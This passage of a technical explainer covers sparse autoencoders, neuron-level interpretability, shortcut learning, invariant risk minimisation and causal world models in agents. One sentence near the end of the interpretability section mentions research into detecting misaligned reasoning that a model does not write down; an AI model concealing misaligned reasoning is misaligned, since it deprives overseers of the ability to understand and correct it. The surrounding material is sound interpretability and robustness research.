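These failures are consistent with the theorems, which apply only when their assumptions hold and a model fits unlimited data perfectly. They do not guarantee that training will find such a model from 60,000 images. Gamella and colleagues reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and tried many training settings, but could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped the second and third methods.

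The test conditions also favoured the methods, because the researchers chose how the five settings influenced one another and so could supply exactly the interventions each method required. Outside the laboratory, an environment may change several latent variables at once, or change them only slightly. Success in the chamber would therefore not guarantee success elsewhere, but a method that fails in the chamber is unlikely to work on harder systems.

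Choosing between training runs is also still a problem. The original CITRIS experiments selected models with a measure that requires the true latent variables. Gamella and colleagues left that measure out because a real user would not have those variables. Selecting models by their fit to new data worked as a substitute in most of von Kügelgen and colleagues' two-variable simulations. This method can help only when the data rule out the false solutions, since a model with distorted latent variables can fit data from one fixed distribution just as well as the true model.

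## Latent variables inside neural networks

The people who run a neural network can record every number it computes. They can also change one of those numbers and rerun the network on the same input, which gives them the matched pairs that Brehmer and colleagues' method needs and that are rare outside simulators. This makes a trained network an unusually good place to look for latent variables.

When a language model processes the word "dog", each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the list has 768 entries, and none is labeled with a meaning such as "dog" or "animal". Here the activations are the observed variables, and the latent variables are the concepts that the network tracks in its input and uses to produce its output.

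### More concepts than neurons

Early studies found that some neurons, units that each compute a single number, respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) cites one in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These findings were discouraging because researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, which would be the simplest case.

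The leading explanation was superposition. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept its own direction in the space of activations, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The five directions could be 72 degrees apart, with "dog" at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations are enough to identify it. But if "dog" and "heart" are present together, their sum points in exactly the direction of "apple", at 0.62 of its usual length. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

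Larger networks have much more room. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is perpendicular, so thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. But the small overlaps add up. Suppose 4,096 concepts have random directions, and 40 of them are present with strength 1. Measuring the activations along the direction of an absent concept should give 0, but the reading is typically off by about 0.23. The largest of the 4,056 false readings will be around 0.8, which is higher than the readings for some of the concepts that are present.

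### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activations x and computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The code z has far more entries than x, but σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and $\hat{x}$ rebuilds the activations as a sum of the few directions whose entries in z are not zero. Each direction is a feature, a candidate latent variable. The original form of training minimises

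$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total activation in the code. A popular variant called TopK drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses autoencoders with 4,096 features for Pythia-160M and allows 40 features to be active at once.

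*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the idea builds on decades of work on sparse coding. It is also close to overcomplete ICA, which has more sources than observed variables. Sparse sources are usually far from Gaussian, since they are zero most of the time and occasionally large.

To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. This description rests only on a correlation, so researchers then test it by intervening on the feature. To delete feature $i$, we subtract $z_i d_i$ from the activations, where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its direction, and let the network finish its computation. To steer with the feature, we raise $z_i$ instead. If the feature represents "dog", deleting it should make words about dogs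 less likely.

### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose for now that we know the directions in D and want only the code. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, two different codes with at most k active features each cannot give the same activations. If $Dz = Dz'$ for two such codes, then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so independence forces z and z′ to be equal. The five directions in the plane meet the independence condition for k = 1, because any two of them are independent. They don't meet it for k = 2, which is why "dog" plus "heart" can give the same activations as "apple".

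With real activations there is always some error, so the directions also need to be nearly perpendicular. The usual condition is that, for some small δ,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse z. Nobody can check this directly, because there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096.

If we have to learn the directions as well, the concepts must also appear in enough different combinations, because we could never separate two concepts that always occur together. Under these conditions, the data can identify the features up to order and scale. The general impossibility theorem for nonlinear latent variables doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't assume sparsity or linearity.

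Latent variables are hard to recover from language models because many concepts are correlated, and a single word in a long passage may involve many at once. Networks may also represent some quantities along curves, which an autoencoder can only approximate with many linear pieces.

### How sparsity can favour the wrong features

Suppose a network represents "animal" by the direction a and "dog" by a perpendicular direction d. Half of the passages about animals are about dogs, with activations a + d, and the rest are about other animals, with activations a. We would like the autoencoder to learn a and d. But it could instead learn a and the combined direction (a + d)/√2. Both dictionaries rebuild every passage perfectly, and they have different costs:

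| Passage | Total activation with a and d | With a and (a + d)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| About dogs | 2 | 1.41 |
| About other animals | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.21 |

The second dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty. No dictionary whose directions have length 1 can do better, because the total activation is always at least the length of x. The feature that looks like "animal" now fires for cats and horses but not for dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the dog feature has absorbed part of the animal concept. A detector based on the "animal" feature would miss every dog, and deleting the "dog" feature would also delete the information that the passage was about an animal.

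An autoencoder can also merge correlated concepts into one feature. Suppose two concepts, a and b, are perpendicular, and of the passages that contain either, 90% contain both, 5% only a and 5% only b. The autoencoder has two features and may use one per passage. If it learns a and b separately, it loses one concept in 90% of these passages, for an average squared error of 0.9. If it learns (a + b)/√2 and a, the average squared error is 0.025. Engineers who steered with the merged feature would always change both concepts.

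### Whether two runs find the same features

One basic check is to compare autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points. Nelson and colleagues did this by matching up the features from each pair of runs. For standard TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, or an angle of about 36 degrees. On the same input, 40% of the features active in either run were active in both. Each run had 40 active features, so about 23 were shared. Chance would give less than one, so the runs recovered much of the same structure, but analysts relying on different runs would still describe the same input quite differently.

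Two autoencoders can have exactly the same dictionary of directions and still encode the same point with entirely different features. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two more in the same plane. If the first pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second pair is proportional to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), then the point (1, 1) is equal to 1 unit of each of the first pair or 0.745 units of each of the second.

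They tried three repairs, each added to the one before:

- **Signed activations.** Standard autoencoders allow only positive activations, so they often learn both a direction and its opposite. Allowing negative values frees up that space.
- **A penalty on overlap.** This pushes features that are active together towards being perpendicular. The measure is the sum of a feature's squared cosines with 79 others, averaged over the features. Random directions would give about 0.10. The standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and the penalty brought this down to 0.11.
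- **A multi-step encoder.** The usual encoder reads off all the features in one pass. The new one takes five passes, so it can correct for interference from the features it has already found.

They tested these on Pythia-160M and on artificial data made from 4,096 known random directions.

| Version | Error, artificial | Overlap, artificial | Error, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
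| Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Signed activations | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| Plus overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Plus multi-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the full set of repairs worked almost perfectly. The multi-step encoder accounted for most of the improvement, as we would expect from the false readings of up to 0.8 in the earlier calculation. The results on the language model were disappointing. Signed activations helped the most, but adding the penalty lost some of that gain, and the multi-step encoder then reduced the overlap to slightly below its starting value. But the multi-step encoder also gave the lowest error, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is with training and not with what the encoder can represent. On a vision model, the version with the overlap penalty was the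 most stable, at 0.59 compared with 0.52 for the standard version.

They also prove that the directions and codes of two repaired autoencoders match, up to order and sign, if both autoencoders reconstruct the activations accurately, their features are nearly perpendicular in the combinations that actually occur, and the data are varied enough. The error in this match shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, but reconstruction errors of 0.15 or more, on activations scaled to length 1, are far from zero. When they checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that one assumption was too weak and strengthened it.

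A dictionary can also be stable across runs without capturing the network's own concepts. In the dog example, the penalty might lead every run to learn the same dictionary, with an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs.

### When the concepts are there to find

All of this assumes that concepts lie along straight directions in the first place. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to predict labels would arrange its latent variables that way. They assume that the true probability of each label y depends on the latent variables z through

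$$p(y \mid z) \propto \exp(w_y \cdot z),$$

and that the network computes a representation h(z), then predicts with $q(y \mid z) \propto \exp(u_y \cdot h(z))$. If the network's predictions are exactly right, the log-odds between any two labels must match:

$$(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot h(z) = (w_y - w_{y'}) \cdot z.$$

The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h(z) that affects the predictions must also be linear in z, however complicated the network is. The labels make this possible by providing information that the inputs alone do not.

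The argument requires the network to have at least n′ neurons, where n′ is the number of independent combinations of the latent variables that matter for the labels. With fewer, the network can't match every probability, and its best representation is generally distorted and nonlinear.

A linear representation might still mix many latent variables in each neuron. Zhou and Klindt show that if at most k latent variables are active at once, and the compression from latent variables to labels keeps any two such sparse combinations distinct, then the network's representation does too. In principle, the latent variables can then be recovered by looking for the sparsest explanation of the representation, which is roughly what a sparse autoencoder does.

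In their simulations, a supervised version of this decoding recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, so the information was there. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active and the codes were therefore less sparse.

The theory covers classification tasks such as predicting the next word, but it describes a network at its best possible fit, and only the representation that feeds the final prediction. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on middle layers, where the theory does not imply that concepts are linear.

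### Tests against known concepts

We usually can't check features against the truth, because nobody knows a language model's concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, got around this by generating about 380,000 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could make two of these concepts as correlated as they liked, for example by making most sentences about science positive. They then tested several kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

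Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about 10 of them. This resembles the dog example more than the merged one. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels, matched the concepts much better than any single feature did unless the correlation between concepts was above about 0.9. That is a good reason to use a probe when we know what we are looking for, but probes don't help with concepts nobody has thought of.

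One method worked even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. It learns from how a network's activations change between paired sentences that differ in some concepts. Such pairs provide the same kind of extra information that made latent variables identifiable in causal representation learning.

The steering results were worse than these correlations suggest. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues took the best-matching feature, raised it to five times its maximum activation, and measured the effect on every concept. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones. With weakly correlated concepts, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. (The sum covers several unrelated concepts, so each of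 them usually moved less than the target did.)

When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the features did not seem to interfere with each other. But each feature had several effects of its own. One possible reason is that, as earlier work had found, the features that detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output. Pushing a feature to five times its usual maximum may also put the network into states it never normally reaches.

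### Random baselines and deletion tests

A feature can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and common summary scores often fail to distinguish the results from those for trained models. The word "dog" enters any language model as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list but keep it distinct from the list for another word, such as "saw". An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that activates on "dog", and a person reading the passages that activate it most would readily label it.

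Deletion is a better test because it shows whether the network uses the feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to the simplest case, features that correspond to a single word or other vocabulary item. Deleting such a feature should lower the model's score for that item. They compared each deletion with the deletion of random features of similar strength. The score fell significantly more when they deleted the corresponding feature in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder.

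The effects were often small, though. Over half of the features they examined by category were for ordinary nouns, and deleting one of these lowered the score by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% changed the score by more than 0.1 in either direction. Deleting a feature for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.52 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

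Whether a model appears to "rely on" a feature also depends partly on the choice of autoencoder. Cho and colleagues deleted features for particular words and checked whether each word's rank among the model's candidates in the same layer was no worse than twice its previous rank. With a family of autoencoders called LlamaScope, this was true in 96–98% of cases, which suggests that other features still carried the word. With two other families on Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62–71%. Those results come from different language models, so the autoencoders may not be the whole cause. But even on the same Gemma models, with features for the same words, the other two families differed in how much a deletion disrupted later layers.

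### The case for going back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. The neuron also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. On this account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training, so its triggers can look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't see the steps between them. For example, a language neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

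Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". By Cammarata's estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In 2023, an earlier effort by Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's newer work on GPT-2 XL, which finds one main meaning for about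 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

A sample of 500 is large enough to estimate a share to within about 4 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The problem is clear with "iy" and "do it yourself". They are related by a chain of steps, but someone who knew only that the neuron was active could not tell which was present. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, moves towards a stricter standard by testing whether a short description of a neuron can predict when it fires.

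In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, study what a neuron in a language model contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Each such neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it contributes "John" in both cases.

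They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally had something to do with that fact.

These findings don't rule out superposition, because many neurons add to the same running total, and directions in that total can overlap even if each neuron's contribution is clear. They also don't directly contradict Mueller and colleagues, who found that autoencoder features separated known concepts better than the raw activations did. Those raw activations were the coordinates of a layer's output, which aren't necessarily the hidden units that Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap study.

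Neurons do have one clear advantage as units of analysis. Two analysts who study the same network get the same neurons, whereas two runs of an autoencoder may give them different features. There is also a reason to expect neurons to be meaningful. A network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. This removes the freedom to rotate that causes so much trouble in factor analysis. Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron will represent exactly one latent variable under restrictive conditions, which include non-negative activations, pressure to keep activations small, and exactly as many neurons as latent variables. The last condition seems unlikely to hold in a language model.

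The best unit for practical use may depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without extra training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

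Nanda's other objection, which applies to both neurons and features, is that even a complete list of readable units would not reveal dangerous combinations of them. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. As with the exclusive-or, the information would lie only in the combination, and there are far too many combinations to check one by one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks and now prioritizes narrower problems, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

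## Hidden variables and performance on new data

A network can rely on a shortcut, which is a variable that predicts the labels well in the training data but poorly elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network fails on cows at the beach because it has learned to classify the landscape. The landscape is a latent variable here, since the dataset's labels record only the animal.

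Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears on each background half the time. Suppose the bird's visible shape identifies its kind 90% of the time in both sets.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use | Accuracy on waterbirds on land |
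|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Using both clues would not help. If their errors are independent within each kind of bird, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of training images, while the shape is right and the background wrong in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The background is therefore more likely to be right whenever the clues disagree, so the most accurate classifier on the training data ignores shape. More data of the same kind would not change this.

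Real networks usually rely on the background only in part. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained in the ordinary way had 97.3% accuracy overall, with the four combinations of bird and background in the same proportions as in training. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 63.3%. This worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut.

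### Relations that hold in every environment

Comparing data from different environments can reveal shortcuts. If grass appears in 80% of cow photographs from one country and 90% from another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Researchers often shuffle data from different sources together before training, which destroys this evidence.

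Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, looks for sets of recorded variables that predict the outcome with the same distribution of errors in every environment, as its direct causes normally do. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chain X₁ → Y → X₂, where

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

X₁ and ε_Y both have variance σ², which differs between environments, and ε₂ has variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone always gives a coefficient of 1. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. X₂ is the better predictor in both environments, but its coefficient would fall to 0.5 in a third environment where σ² is 1. (The test of Peters and colleagues would reject even X₁ here, because the spread of the errors changes too.)

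Individual pixels are not causes of anything we want to predict, so for images we also have to learn which variables to use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ such that one classifier w, applied to Φ, is the best possible in every environment at once. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

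This is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation in which Φ outputs the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The second term measures whether multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. In their main test, they coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape matched it 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only colour, fitted to the pooled data, has log-odds of ±1.73, which correspond to 85% confidence. The best values are ±1.39 in the first environment and ±2.20 in the second, so shrinking the outputs in the first and stretching them in the second would reduce the error, and the penalty is positive.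 A classifier that uses only shape needs no adjustment in either environment.

In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% scored by a network trained on greyscale images.

### Why invariance can mislead

With too few environments, a combination of shortcuts can look stable. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose the background equals 2y plus noise in the first environment and y plus noise in the second, while lighting equals y plus noise in the first and 2y plus noise in the second. Neither feature has a stable relationship with the label, but their sum is 3y plus noise in both environments. If the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, the sign of the sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time,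 and IRM's criterion would not rule it out. In a new environment where background and lighting are both −y plus noise, the same rule is right only 8% of the time.

A third training environment in which both features equal 2y plus noise would show that this sum is unstable, and no other weighted sum of the two would be stable across all three environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove for linear models of this kind that IRM finds the stable predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies partly on unstable features. Photographs may have thousands of unstable features, but few datasets come from thousands of environments.

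The result for nonlinear models is worse. A predictor can behave almost exactly like the stable one wherever the training data lie, and so incur almost no penalty, but rely on the shortcuts everywhere else. If the shortcuts reverse in a sufficiently different environment, its accuracy there is close to zero. The proof shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

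Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the approximation can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to sampling error. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no invariance method consistently beat ordinary training on image tasks once the models were selected carefully.

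### Inferring groups that nobody labelled

IRM requires a label for the environment each example came from. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to reduce its error on the group where that error is currently highest, also requires group labels. Several methods are designed to infer these labels.

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, clusters a network's own representations:

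1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take the activations from the layer before its output and cluster them separately within each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The second step makes sense because a network's prediction depends only on its representation. If the network is less accurate on waterbirds on land than on other waterbirds, it must represent the two groups differently. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups are to separate.

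Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 6% of the blond faces are male, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. The clusters were crude. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of that cluster. On CelebA, clustering the representations of a separate pretrained network gave much purer clusters and raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, but it made results worse on the other datasets.

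The most interesting result came from photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with patches from those without. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster that the researchers had not asked for, in which at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had required a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The network's score for ranking malignant images above benign ones was 0.957 overall, but 0.875 when the benign images were limited to biopsied lesions. GEORGE had found a hidden weakness, but retraining on the clusters barely changed the lower score (0.876).

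Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, uses an ordinary network's mistakes to sort the training examples into two environments, making the network's predictions as unstable as possible between them. If the network relies on the background, then background mostly agrees with the label in one environment and mostly disagrees in the other. An invariance method or group DRO then trains a new network on these environments. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. On the coloured digits, EIIL scored 68.4%, slightly better than IRM with the real environments (65.5% in their experiments).

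A third approach reweights the data using learned latent variables. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues combine a face detector with a variational autoencoder and reweight training images according to the learned latent distributions. They report better overall performance and less racial and gender bias. Giving more weight to rare kinds of face makes sense when a dataset has too few of them. It is less clear that this would help with a shortcut such as background, where land and water are both common and only certain combinations of background and label are rare.

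### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later methods achieve much better results than these early ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents neural classification trees (NCT), which repeatedly split the examples in each class into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. The paper compares NCT with earlier methods, including ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, and DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced between groups.

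| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| EIIL | Validation set | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| DFR | Validation set | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Garg and colleagues copied every figure except NCT's from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect different set-ups. Still, the best methods without group labels now perform nearly as well as methods that use them. *SAGE* (2026) similarly reports 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which uses no group labels, and 89.9% for group DRO.

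Other tests are less reassuring. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) checked the group labels that SpRAy, another heatmap method, produced for several datasets. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels for a minority group were correct. Methods also perform poorly when a group is missing from the training data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.6% in such a test on coloured digits.

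NCT's success depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the intended variable. Suppose background matches the label in a share ρ of cases, and the network's first predictions match the background in a share 1 − ε, whatever the label. Garg and colleagues show that the share of its mistakes that come from minority groups is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

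With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority groups account for 72% of the network's mistakes, although they make up only 5% of the data. But if the network learns shape first, its mistakes are mostly birds with unusual shapes, and separating these from the rest of the data does little to separate the birds by background.

EIIL has the same weakness. When Creager and colleagues made shape a better predictor of the label than colour, the ordinary network used shape and generalised well, but EIIL treated shape as the shortcut and performed poorly.

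### When the data cannot say which variable is stable

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can avoid this problem using only the inputs and labels. Their example has two possible worlds, each with two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each variable matches the label.

| | Shape, environment 1 | Shape, environment 2 | Colour, environment 1 | Colour, environment 2 |
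|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| World B | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is stable in world A and colour in world B. But when we pool the environments, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both worlds. The full joint distributions are identical too. For example, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases. A method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

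Lin and colleagues then built both datasets and gave each a test environment where the unstable variable matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Their general theorem is that any such pooled distribution could also have come from a different process with different stable variables. This resembles the result that unlabelled data from one fixed distribution cannot identify nonlinear latent variables. High scores on Waterbirds do not contradict the theorem. The dataset's designers made background the shortcut, and networks happen to learn background easily, so methods that assume easily learned variables are shortcuts will do well there.

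We also cannot get around the limit by sorting the examples into environments ourselves. If we are free to put each example in either environment, we can make any imperfect predictor look unstable by separating the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The environments have to come from other information, such as the time or place of each photograph.

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns to sort examples into groups using only extra information of this kind. For this to work, the extra information must tell us nothing more about the label once the stable variables are known, and for every unstable variable, there must be some way of sorting the examples so that its relation to the label differs between groups. The first condition means that direct causes and effects of the label can't serve as the extra information.

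ZIN was tested on predicting whether people in photographs were smiling, in data where smiling was correlated with gender. The extra information was other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0%, but it was given environments based on gender itself. So incidental records can partly make up for missing environment labels, although someone still has to judge whether the records meet the conditions.

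### Agents that adapt to many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes well with a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The theatre troupe example illustrates the proof. Suppose an understudy must decide each evening whether to travel to the theatre, without knowing whether the food is tainted or the leading lady is ill. She scores 1 if she travels when the lady is ill or stays at home when the lady is well, and 0 otherwise. We tell her that with probability q someone will taint the food, and that otherwise a doctor will keep the lady well. The lady falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food, so the chance that she is ill is 0.8q. The understudy should travel if this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q exceeds 0.625.

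An outsider who sees only that the understudy's decision switches at 0.625 can infer that tainted food causes illness with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. We can find the probability of illness after good food in the same way, by mixing nights when the food is certainly good with nights when someone makes the lady ill. The understudy should then stay at home once q exceeds 0.556, which implies that the probability is 0.1. The tainted food therefore raises the probability of illness by 0.7, and we can calculate this without recording any illnesses.

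The full theorem says that, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, the optimal decisions under every mixture of such interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's score. The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score, other than through the score itself. A diagnosis meets this condition and a treatment does not.
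- No single way of deciding is best under all conditions.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe, when told what has changed.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal. An understudy who may lose up to 0.02 points per night could switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, so the outsider could only narrow the probability to between 0.784 and 0.816. Weak causal effects can be too small to detect with errors of this size.

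The theorem also implies that if the training data cannot show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no method can guarantee good decisions after every change to X and Y, because such decisions would reveal the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt see this as a justification for causal representation learning.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that pursue goals through a series of actions, which the first condition above excludes. It presents an algorithm for recovering a model of the environment from such an agent's behaviour, and suggests using it to debug agents. Looking ahead matters because an agent that acts optimally but considers only the immediate step need not have learned how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.

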